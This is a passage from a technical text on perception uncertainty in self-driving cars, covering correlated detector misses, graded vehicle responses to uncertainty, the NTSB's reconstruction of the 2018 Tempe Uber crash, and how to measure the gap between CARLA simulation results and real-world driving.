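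Independent misses can cause more collisions than persistent ones. Suppose a car at 20 m/s has 45 metres to stop, can brake at 8 m/s², and releases the brakes in every frame in which it misses the obstacle. If it misses half the frames independently, its braking averages 4 m/s² and it needs 50 metres to stop, so it crashes almost every time. If a single cause instead makes it miss every frame in half of the drives and none in the others, it crashes in only half of the drives. The controller in the Prius test also had no memory, so independent misses could have been worse for it than persistent ones. Persistent misses would be worse for a controller that keeps braking after a single detection.

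A tester can check for persistence using logs from ordinary CARLA runs. The tester first compares the overall miss rate at a given distance with the miss rate in frames that follow a miss. If the detector misses the object in 10% of frames at 30 metres but in 60% of those that come straight after a miss, the misses are not independent. The tester can also count the misses in each drive. If a few drives contain nearly all of them, the cause probably lasts for the whole approach.

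If the cause is known, the tester can measure detection separately under each condition, such as clear weather and fog, and calculate separate bounds. Otherwise, the tester can add to the model whether the previous frame was a miss. This roughly doubles the number of squares on the board and requires more data. Neither change fully handles a hidden cause that lasts for the whole drive, because the previous frame gives only partial information about it.

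Persistence also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The constant-speed runs produced about nine frames per drive in each 5-metre bin, or about 4,300 per bin over 500 drives. If the correlation between frames from the same drive were 0.5, these would be equivalent to only about 900 independent frames, and the interval should be roughly twice as wide.

### What the bound covers

If the assumptions hold, a bound calculated at 95% confidence has at most a 5% risk of leaving out the true collision rate. The 95% refers to the measurements behind the bound, not the chance of a safe stop. Besides independence, the guarantee requires the logistic curve to capture the full variation within each bin and the motion model to include everything the car could do. Cleaveland and colleagues prove the result under these conditions and report that the condition on the curve largely held in their tests.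 They leave the theory behind that condition to future work.

The true collision rate in this guarantee is the simulated car's. The detection probabilities came from CARLA's images of a red Prius, so the bound does not cover a white van, or the same Prius in fog if the measurements did not include fog. More simulated runs narrow the confidence intervals but do not make the images more realistic. If YOLO11 detects CARLA's Prius at 60 metres but a real one only at 40, the bound can be far too optimistic for real roads even if the calculation is correct.

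However, the method doesn't require simulated images. It needs only a list of distances and whether the car was detected at each, which a developer could collect by driving a real camera towards a parked car at low speed, as in the CARLA runs. The braking model could then calculate what would happen at 72 km/h without anyone risking a crash.

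## Letting the vehicle act on its uncertainty

The braking controllers in the previous section responded only to objects that the detector reported. A car with an uncertainty signal can also respond when the signal is high, before it is clear whether anything is wrong. In several of the earlier tests, most alarms were false, so a response has to be worthwhile even if the perception system is usually right when an alarm goes off.

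### Five responses and their costs

| Response | How it can help | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance and gives the detector more frames | Lost time, and a queue behind the car |
| Keep more distance | Leaves room for errors in position or for an undetected object | Lost progress, or no usable path in a narrow street |
| Plan for several explanations of the scene | Avoids manoeuvres that are safe under only one of them | Extra computation and hesitation at junctions |
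| Switch to another sensor or model | May settle what the object is | Delay and computing costs |
| Stop | Prevents or softens a crash if the alarm comes early enough | A blocked lane and a risk of being hit from behind |

Slowing down a little shortens the stopping distance a lot, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With one second of reaction time on a dry road, the formula from the stop-sign study gives a stopping distance of 27 metres from 50 km/h and 20 metres from 40 km/h. If the alarm was false, driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 km/h for five seconds delays the car by only about one second.

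Needless hard braking is more dangerous. When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the car behind avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within the time gap between them. A driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the car ahead if it braked to a stop.

Rear-end crashes were common in at least one test fleet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the records of Uber's automated test cars after one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not give the causes, so needless braking may not have contributed.

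### Slowing down and stopping

A graded response reserves the strongest action for the highest uncertainty, so most false alarms cause little disruption. Manchingal and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a real Formula Student racing car, which drives on tracks marked with coloured cones. A random-set network classified the road ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. The car drove at the full requested speed while the entropy of the prediction was below 2.2. It slowed to 90% of that speed once the entropy reached 2.2, to 80% at 2.3 and to 60% at 2.4, and it cut the throttle entirely at 2.6.

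These thresholds are high, since entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits with seven classes. The car would not slow down if the classifier split its prediction equally between a hard left and a hard right, or even among four classes. When the classifier mistook hard right turns for easy left ones in the test images, its entropy averaged 2.31 bits, enough to reduce the speed by only 20%.

On a regular course, the car followed the requested speed closely for the first 35 seconds. It then slowed briefly in some turns and almost stopped in a few tighter or more ambiguous sections. On a second course, with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6 between about 15 and 45 seconds, and the car repeatedly slowed almost to a stop.

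The car therefore slowed more on the confusing course, as intended. But the published results are speed traces. They don't include counts of cones hit or departures from the track, or laps without the speed control for comparison. They also don't show whether the classifier was wrong when the car nearly stopped on the regular course. If it was right, those slowdowns were false alarms. The classifier's uncertainty was only an indirect guide to whether the car's path was safe, because the path came from a separate cone detector and LiDAR.

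In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) tested a blunter rule in CARLA. Their driving model, EnDfuser, generates 128 possible paths from each frame and calculates the speed each implies. If the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold, the car brakes to a stop. The best thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2 km/h.

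On the LAV benchmark, the rule raised the driving score by 1.7% and prevented 0.05 vehicle collisions per kilometre. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time on more routes and the driving score did not improve. Wintel and colleagues chose the thresholds using the benchmark results, so these small gains may be overestimated.

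The extra timeouts suggest that a car that stops when uncertain can get stuck. Once it is stationary, the next frame may look almost the same as the last, so the uncertainty stays high and the car does not move. A stopping rule therefore needs a way to restart the car, such as creeping forward for a better view. Testers also need a measure that gives credit for stopping correctly. CARLA's driving score does not, as Bulat and colleagues showed with their blocked gaps.

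### Keeping more distance

A planner can also leave more room around other vehicles when their predicted positions are less certain. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, using nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator based on recordings of real traffic. Their planner draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and plans a path that avoids it. The ellipse is large enough to contain the vehicle with a chosen probability, so it grows as the prediction becomes less certain.

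To measure the effects of too much or too little caution, they multiplied the predicted variances by a constant before planning. Multiplying the variance by four doubles the width of the ellipse. In the table, progress is relative to an expert driver's, and time to collision is calculated assuming that everyone keeps their current speed.

| Variance multiplied by | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
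|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.70 | 2.3 s | 0.76 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 2.4 s | 0.77 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 3.2 s | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.8 s | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.0 s | 0.64 |

Smaller ellipses let the car make more progress but left it closer to other vehicles. Larger ones lowered the overall score without visibly improving safety. The times to collision have standard errors of about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, so their exact order is unreliable, but the results don't suggest that more caution is always safer.

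Shah and colleagues also conclude that passing class uncertainty to the planner improves driving. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 using HAICU, a predictor that can take class probabilities as input, and 0.55 using a similar predictor that cannot. But this test ran on nuPlan, which doesn't supply class probabilities, so the result is better evidence that realistic uncertainty about position helps.

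### An agent that knows which cars are missing

In the tests so far, the researchers wrote the rule that connected uncertainty to driving. Grabowsky and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to let an agent learn its own rule in CARLA 0.9.15. The agent drove 150 metres along a straight road in Town 2 and controlled only the throttle and brake. Two cars ahead braked periodically, and another followed behind.

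The agent received a small overhead map of the road instead of using a camera or a classifier. The researchers could delete the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them from the map. The deleted cars were still on the road, and the agent could hit them. In the mixed condition, the program randomly selected one of these four deletions or a correct map, and changed the selection every 50 to 400 time steps.

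The study compared three agents:

- the clear-view agent, which trained with a correct map
- the uninformed agent, which trained with mixed deletions and no warning
- the informed agent, which trained with mixed deletions and a code that named the current deletion

Each agent trained for two million time steps and then drove 60 test episodes per condition. An episode failed if the agent hit another car, took more than 7,500 steps, or covered less than 3 metres in the first 500 steps. The paper's text gives only some of the completion rates, but the rest can be calculated from the differences in its appendix tables.

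| Test condition | Clear-view agent | Uninformed agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| Nearest car ahead always deleted | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Both cars ahead always deleted | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| All other cars always deleted | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Mixed deletions | 0% | 58% | 33% |

The clear-view agent had learned to rely on its map, so it accelerated into cars missing from it. Training with deletions helped a great deal in the mixed condition, but the informed agent completed fewer episodes than the uninformed one in every test. The appendix shows how the agents drove under mixed deletions.

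| Average under mixed deletions | Clear-view agent | Uninformed agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps spent braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Distance to the car ahead | 22.7 m | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |
| Distance travelled | 53.0 m | 132.8 m | 115.9 m |
| Length of the episode | 552 steps | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |

Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the information helped the agent adapt and generally finish its task faster while accounting for risk. The informed agent did drive less defensively, braking less and following more closely. But its shorter episodes are poor evidence of faster completion, because the average includes episodes that ended early in a crash. The informed agent also earned 16% less than the uninformed agent of the reward that training aimed to maximize.

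There is some evidence that the informed agent adapted its distance to the car ahead. It stayed 24 metres behind when the map was correct and 29 to 30 metres behind when one or both cars ahead were missing from the map. In one illustrated episode, it correctly closed to between 10 and 15 metres when only the car behind was missing. However, the uninformed agent also increased its distance when cars ahead were missing, from 29 to 32 metres. It could partly infer the deletion because the road suddenly looked empty.

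The informed agent completed 20 of 60 test episodes and the uninformed agent completed 35, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance in the episodes. This doesn't prove that the information is harmful. An agent can always ignore an extra input, so the best possible informed agent would do at least as well as the best uninformed one. This agent evidently did not learn to use the input well. But the study compares only one trained agent per condition, and reinforcement learning can give quite different results when repeated. Training several agents per condition would show whether the difference is consistent.

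The reward may have contributed. The agent earned 3 to 5 points per metre, depending on how early it covered the distance, and lost 50 for a failure. The penalty for a crash therefore equalled the reward for 10 to 17 metres of progress, though the agent also lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. A real car should put far more weight on avoiding crashes.

A comparison with a simple slow driver would also have been useful. The clear-view agent averaged 0.044 metres per step when following the other cars with a correct map. A car holding a steady 0.03 metres per step would probably have fallen behind them and finished in 5,000 steps without using the map.

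The informed agent received perfect information, through a code that changed at the same moment as the deletion and identified the missing cars. A real uncertainty signal would sometimes be late or wrong, and could rarely identify what the detector had missed. Even with perfect information, the agent failed two-thirds of the mixed episodes. The study therefore shows that uncertainty information can change how an agent drives, but not that it makes the driving safer.

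### How changing classifications defeated prediction in Tempe

Real classifiers can also switch an object's label while continuing to detect it. This happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, which NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

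| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
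| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It therefore treated the pedestrian as a new object after each change and could not work out that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

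The car had enough room to stop when its software first classified the woman as a bicycle, but the software predicted that the bicycle would stay out of the car's way. By calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even though the software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second.

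Uber's system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, but it suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Even without the delay, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The system was also designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a crash.

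Classification was one of several causes. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her, and it lists Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. A second system can act as a backup only if engineers solve these problems first.

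After the crash, Uber made its software keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms from removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

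A test that only checked for a box around the pedestrian would have counted her as detected for more than five seconds. To catch this failure in CARLA, a tester can log every tracked object's class and predicted path over time. The number of recent class changes is an uncertainty signal that is easy to compute, and it can be high even when the confidence score in each frame is high. The tester can also deliberately change the class while leaving the position correct, and check whether the planner still predicts the crossing. Apollo failed a similar test, described in the previous section, when it kept treating a jaywalking pedestrian as a new object.

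### Carrying several explanations into the plan

A planner can consider several possible classifications of an object at once instead of replacing one with another. If the object might be a bicycle following the lane or a pedestrian crossing it, the planner can choose a speed that is safe in both cases until the object's movement shows which it is.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, built a driving system along these lines and tested it in CARLA on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of what may be happening, such as "the cyclist is about to cross", and gives each a weight. About twice a second, it updates the descriptions and scores how well each fits the new image. The new weight is proportional to

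old weight × exp(score / β)

where the scores run from 0.1 to 1 and β sets how quickly the weights respond. A faster controller plans the path about ten times a second, using the latest descriptions and weights.

The comparison system used the same models but wrote a single description from the current image each time. Keeping several descriptions raised the average driving score from 68.5 to 81.4 and the share of successful routes from 41% to 54%. In scenarios that test giving way, the success rate rose from 30% to 70%. These gains are much larger than those Wintel and colleagues got from their stopping rule. However, the single-description system also had no memory of earlier descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from the memory.

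The car also became slower, with Bench2Drive's efficiency measure, which covers speed, falling 15% from 134.8 to 114.8. The effect on the driving score depends on the scoring rules. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Bench2Drive's own rules report speed separately, while the CARLA v2 rules multiply the driving score by 0.7 for each instance of driving too slowly. Two such penalties would roughly halve the score for a route. The driving model Hydra-NeXt scored 73.9 under Bench2Drive's rules and 65.9 under the CARLA v2 rules. Tests of a cautious planner should therefore use both sets of rules, or at least report speed alongside the score.

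The weights can also become overconfident. Suppose two descriptions start with equal weights and then repeatedly score 0.9 and 0.4, with β = 0.5. The better-scoring description has a weight of 0.73 after one update and 0.98 after four, which takes about two seconds. This increase is reasonable if each image provides new evidence, but the wrong description can gain weight just as fast if the same shadow misleads the model in every image. Shi and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities, so a planner shouldn't treat 0.98 as a 2% chance of error.

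The controller also plans from a weighted average of the descriptions in numerical form, rather than planning for each one separately. If a pedestrian has a 10% chance of stepping out, a planner that averages may barely slow down, while one that checks each possibility could still keep enough room to stop.

### Asking another model when the answer matters

Uncertainty about an object often makes no difference to the plan. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use this to decide when a car should send its camera image to a larger model on a remote server. Their system, SIGMA, generates several versions of the scene that fit the car's uncertain detections and plans a path for each. It then estimates how much the plan would improve if the car knew which version was true. In simplified form,

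expected gain = sum of P(version) × (cost of current plan − cost of best plan for that version)

Suppose a car plans to steer around an unknown object, which would take three extra seconds. There is a 70% chance the object is an empty bag the car could safely drive over, so identifying it would save 2.1 seconds on average. If the object were on the pavement, the car would take the same path whatever it was, so the gain would be zero. SIGMA contacts the server only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of asking, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

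Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA in CARLA with a car that never sent queries and one that sent a query every five seconds. The 110-metre route contained seven familiar vehicles and four unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones and a trash can. SIGMA finished in 22.4 seconds with two queries, and the car that sent them every five seconds took 24.1 seconds with four. The car that never sent queries treated every unfamiliar object as an obstacle and took 25.9 seconds.

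At a crossroads with a doghouse and an unfamiliar moving truck, that caution hurt performance much more. The car that made no queries failed every time because its planner could not find a path it rated as safe. The car that queried at fixed intervals stayed behind the truck and finished in 23.4 seconds, while SIGMA overtook the truck and finished in 17.3. But on the first route, with only one unfamiliar object and a lower speed, querying at fixed intervals was nearly a second faster than SIGMA.

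These savings depend on the car's own detector recognizing unfamiliar objects. On test images with object types it had never seen, it flagged 61% of the unfamiliar objects. If the detector misses an object or confidently mistakes it for a familiar one, the simulated versions of the scene may all be wrong, and nothing prompts the car to ask.

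## Comparing simulated results with real cameras and vehicles

Most of the driving tests described so far took place in simulators. On a road, the same detector receives different images and the car responds differently to its brakes. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, mapped 235 studies of this gap, 45 of which used CARLA. They warn that a simulator can miss failures that occur on the road, which creates false confidence, and can produce failures that never occur there, which engineers then waste time fixing.

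### Four parts of the gap

Appearance covers how surfaces, light and objects look. CARLA builds its streets from a limited library of 3D models, so a test car may pass the same clean stop sign hundreds of times, while real signs fade, bend and collect stickers. Rendered images also tend to have less varied fine texture than photographs (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*). If the detector was trained on photographs, rendering can raise its uncertainty signal in every frame, as it can with out-of-distribution scores. If the detector was trained in CARLA, the test images are familiar and uniform, so the signal will probably be lower than it would be on a real road.

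Simulated sensors can leave out some of the physics of real ones. A real camera adds noise in the dark, blurs fast movement and needs a moment to adjust when the car leaves a tunnel. A simulated camera without these effects makes night scenes too easy for the detector, so its measured errors and uncertainty are too low. CARLA's standard LiDAR calculates each point's intensity from distance and a fixed attenuation setting, so a black car returns as strong a signal as a white one at the same distance. According to the manual for the Unreal Engine 4 versions, weather settings affect only what cameras see. Unless the tester also changes the LiDAR's own settings, dense fog won't degrade its data, and a monitor that compares camera with LiDAR will look better than it is.

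The same rule means that simulated rain doesn't make the road slippery, so a car in CARLA may stop in time after an alarm that would come too late on a real wet road. Braking also changes the images, because the front of the car dips and shifts every object in the frame. A signal that compares consecutive frames, such as the rolling version of dropout, partly measures that shift. If the simulated suspension is too stiff, the signal will be too low during braking.

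Which objects appear in a scenario, and how often, can change calibration even when the images are perfect. For example, a detector might give a score of about 0.9 to 90% of stop signs and to 5% of similar objects, such as red shop signs. In a CARLA test with equal numbers of both, 95% of the detections with that score are correct. On a street with ten similar objects for every stop sign, only 64% of them are correct. The detector responds to each object as before, but its score of 0.9 is slightly too low in the test and much too high on the street.

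### Thick fog or unfamiliar rendering?

When a detector trained on photographs gives uncertain predictions in a foggy CARLA scene, the fog may be hiding the pedestrian, or the rendering may differ too much from the training photographs. Separating these causes requires more than one version of the scene, and four are enough. The table shows invented values for a classifier's average entropy in bits.

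| Source of the images | Clear | Fog | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| CARLA | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Here rendering adds 0.30 bits in both clear and foggy weather, and fog adds 0.40 bits in both photographs and CARLA images. A tester who compared only the clear photograph with the foggy CARLA image would attribute the whole 0.70-bit difference to fog.

If the entropy in real fog were 1.10 bits instead, fog would add 0.90 bits on the road and only 0.40 in CARLA. Subtracting the value for clear CARLA scenes would then no longer correct the estimate. The smaller increase in CARLA could mean that the simulated fog is too thin. It could also occur because entropy has a maximum, and the rendering has already raised it closer to that limit. The tester should also count missed pedestrians in all four versions.

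The foggy photograph is usually the hardest of the four to obtain. Three studies in the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues used test chambers that produce artificial fog, rain or spray. Another option is to alter only the condition of interest in a real image. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) did this for darkness, using a physical model of camera noise to turn real images into low-light ones. It then compared a person detector's results on real and synthetic dark images, in three repetitions with sets of 500. The average results were similar, with overlapping error bars, except when a detection had to match the true box very closely (an IoU of 0.8). These synthetic images may therefore be good enough for testing whether a detector finds a person in the dark, but less so for testing how precisely it places the box.

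### How to run a matched comparison

The tester first needs real and simulated images of the same scene from the same camera position. Virtual KITTI 2 recreates drives from the real KITTI dataset, with a virtual camera that follows the recorded path frame by frame, and includes versions in fog and rain. Together, the two datasets supply three of the four kinds of image in the fog comparison, all except real fog. To do the same in CARLA, the tester has to rebuild a street, place objects at measured positions and copy the real camera's height, resolution and field of view.

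When exact copies are impractical, testers can compare groups of images with similar content. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) measures how much a detector's performance differs between similar groups and what share of each dataset has a counterpart in the other. If most simulated images have a real counterpart but few real images have a simulated one, the simulator is repetitive and misses much of the variety of real scenes. A small performance difference would then apply only to the scenes the simulator covers.

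Next, the tester freezes the network's weights, the image resizing, the score threshold and any calibration temperature. Choosing a new threshold for CARLA would hide part of the gap that the test should measure.

The tester then compares errors object by object. The numbers below are for 200 invented signs, each with a real and a simulated image.

| | Found in CARLA | Missed in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
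| Found on the road | 160 | 10 |
| Missed on the road | 20 | 10 |

The overall miss rates are fairly close, at 10% in CARLA and 15% on the road, but CARLA reproduced only 10 of the 30 real misses. Half of the misses in CARLA did not occur on the road. The overlap is still greater than chance, since two unrelated sets of misses with these rates would share only about three signs.

For calibration, testers should compare accuracy within each score bin rather than compare two ECE values. If detections with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time in CARLA and 70% of the time on the road, accuracy differs from the score by 0.1 in both cases. The ECE would be the same, although the detector is underconfident in CARLA and overconfident on the road. Testers should also calculate the signal's AUROC separately on the simulated and real images.

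Finally, the tester checks whether the conditions have the same order of difficulty. These miss rates are also invented.

| Condition | Missed in CARLA | Missed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 4% | 8% |
| Rain | 9% | 12% |
| Night | 12% | 25% |
| Low sun | 15% | 22% |
| Fog | 30% | 28% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

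where n is the number of conditions and d is the difference between a condition's two ranks. Only night and low sun swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. With five conditions, agreement this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With only three, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

A developer could rely on this ranking to decide which conditions need the most road testing, but not to calculate a collision rate, because the miss rate at night in CARLA is half the real one. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research in which simulation reproduced many of the performance trends from real tests of object detectors. This supports using simulated rankings, but is much weaker evidence that simulated error rates are accurate.

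### Which failures transferred on a small vehicle

A comparison of detector outputs can't show whether the car would still crash. In an earlier experiment, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with a Donkey Car, a small model vehicle, on indoor tracks no more than 6 metres long. They used a simulator built on the Unity game engine, not CARLA, and compared four test modes:

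- software simulation, with a simulated car, sensors and surroundings
- vehicle-in-the-loop, in which the physical car drives but receives simulated sensor data
- mixed reality, in which the physical car uses its real sensors and a program adds virtual obstacles to their data
- physical driving, with real sensors and real obstacles

For the two middle modes, infrared cameras tracked the car's position about 100 times per second so the simulator could render the scene from the right viewpoint.

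The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system steered from camera images and was trained on about 180,000 real examples recorded in the first of two rooms. The modular system used a depth sensor and grouped nearby points into obstacles, without a learned classifier. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| System and scene | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical driving |
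|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With hard obstacles, the end-to-end system failed every simulated run but no physical ones. It had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. In the new room, the physical car left the track in all three runs, probably because the background was unfamiliar. The simulator did not reproduce that unfamiliarity, and the simulated car completed every run. The simulated results therefore understated the system's reliability with hard obstacles and overstated it in the new room, so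 no single correction factor could have fixed them.

The modular system failed with hard obstacles in physical driving but not in software simulation. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs in both settings. Perception errors therefore caused the physical failures, and the simulated depth sensor's data was too clean to reproduce them.

Correct vehicle motion alone did not help much. Under the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the physical one, and its left turns were 45% tighter. Using the physical car removed almost all of this error, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs with hard obstacles when given simulated images. The published motion figures also include a 70% lower average speed for the simulated car, which is hard to reconcile with a longer distance over the same three seconds.

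Mixed reality matched the number of physical failures in every scene, and the modular system hit obstacles at the same place in both modes. But four failures in eight runs fits a wide range of true failure rates, so the match could be partly luck. A difference of four failures to none in eight runs would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the true rates were equal. The end-to-end system's difference of five failures to none is much stronger evidence. Neither system classified objects or reported its uncertainty, so the experiment shows how differences in sensor data can reverse a test result, but not how they affect an uncertainty signal.

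### Training on CARLA's event camera

Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, measured the gap between CARLA's event camera and real ones by training seven copies of the same model to detect vehicles and pedestrians at intersections. Each copy was trained on a different mix of CARLA data and real recordings. The cameras were fixed beside the road rather than on a car. The table gives the mean average precision, out of 100, for five of the seven copies.

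| Real share of training data | Day and night test | Night test | Validation set, about half simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| 14% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| 43% | 10.6 | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| 71% | 13.0 | 12.2 | 33.2 |
| 86% | 15.7 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

On the day and night test, the model trained mostly on real data scored nearly four times as high as the one trained only in CARLA. At an IoU of 0.5, a looser requirement for box position, the scores were 36.1 and 11.2. The model trained only in CARLA did much better on the validation set, where nearly half the data came from the simulator. A team that validated on simulated data alone would probably have overestimated that model's performance even more.

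The size of the gap is uncertain. The paper describes the test data as entirely real in one place and as 53% real in another. There was only one training run per mix, so chance may have contributed to the sharp drop from 33.2 to 12.2 in the last column. CARLA ran at 30 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre between frames, while a real event camera records changes within microseconds. Tan and colleagues note that CARLA's event camera needs a higher frame rate than ordinary cameras, so the low frame rate may explain some of the gap.

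The experiment measures how well training in CARLA transfers to real data, whereas testing in CARLA usually involves a detector trained on real data. To measure how much such a detector's results differ between simulation and reality, a tester would train it only on real recordings and compare its results on matched real and simulated intersections.

### Similar outputs from different evidence

In clear weather, a detector may give a stop sign the same score in a photograph and in its CARLA copy while relying on different features, such as the lettering in the photograph and the unusually clean red surface in CARLA. Fog that blurs the letters would then affect the two scores differently.

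Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such cases using 96 KITTI photographs with matching scenes in Virtual KITTI 2. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every photograph in the style of Virtual KITTI 2. The researchers then ran three frozen models on the photographs and the generated images. One model predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

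To find the evidence behind an output, a program searches for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount. The places where it has to change the pixels most form a map of the decisive evidence. The program makes one map for the photograph and one for the synthetic image, reduces both to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and calculates

distance = average of (photograph's value − synthetic image's value)² over all cells

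A large distance means that the decisive evidence has moved or changed in strength.

In 426 cases (14.8%), the image and the output looked faithful but the evidence differed substantially. The expected share would have been 13.5% if the two kinds of agreement were unrelated. The correlation between output agreement and the distance was weak, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. Agreement between outputs therefore gave almost no indication of whether a model had used the same evidence.

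A control test gives some reason to trust the maps. The researchers retrained one copy of the steering model to use a small patch in the corner of the image and another to keep using the road. Both copies' outputs matched the original model's equally well. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and it was about twice as far from the original model's map as the second copy's map was.

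The method is imprecise. A second way of mapping the evidence agreed well with the first for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Such noise weakens any correlation, so output agreement may be more informative than it appears for those two models. The label "faithful" was also relative. Average output agreement was only 0.45 out of 1 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, so many cases labelled "faithful" were still poor copies. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding scenes to inspect by hand, not as proof of safety. It takes about a second per image for each model, so it is practical for a few hundred matched scenes.

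### Image translation

Image translation is one way to narrow the appearance gap. A trained network makes each rendered frame look more like a photograph and is meant to preserve the scene. The *CARLA2Real* tool (2024) does this for CARLA, and Cosmos Transfer1, included with CARLA 0.9.16, can do the same.

Conversion can alter or invent details. It also takes extra computing time and leaves the car's motion unchanged, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in the small-vehicle study. In uncertainty tests, a conversion network trained mainly on clear photographs might also thin out fog as if it were a flaw. The tester can check this by converting both the clear and the foggy version of a scene. If fog raised the miss rate by 20 percentage points before conversion and only 5 afterwards, the network has probably removed some of the fog, or at least some of its effect.

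Hofmeijer and colleagues report that when simulated images are used for training, varying the lighting, textures and backgrounds often improves a detector's performance on real images more than greater realism does. They also report that adding even a few real images can help considerably. These findings don't carry over directly to testing, because a varied set of unrealistic scenes doesn't measure how well a detector copes with a real street.

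### Neural reconstruction of recorded drives

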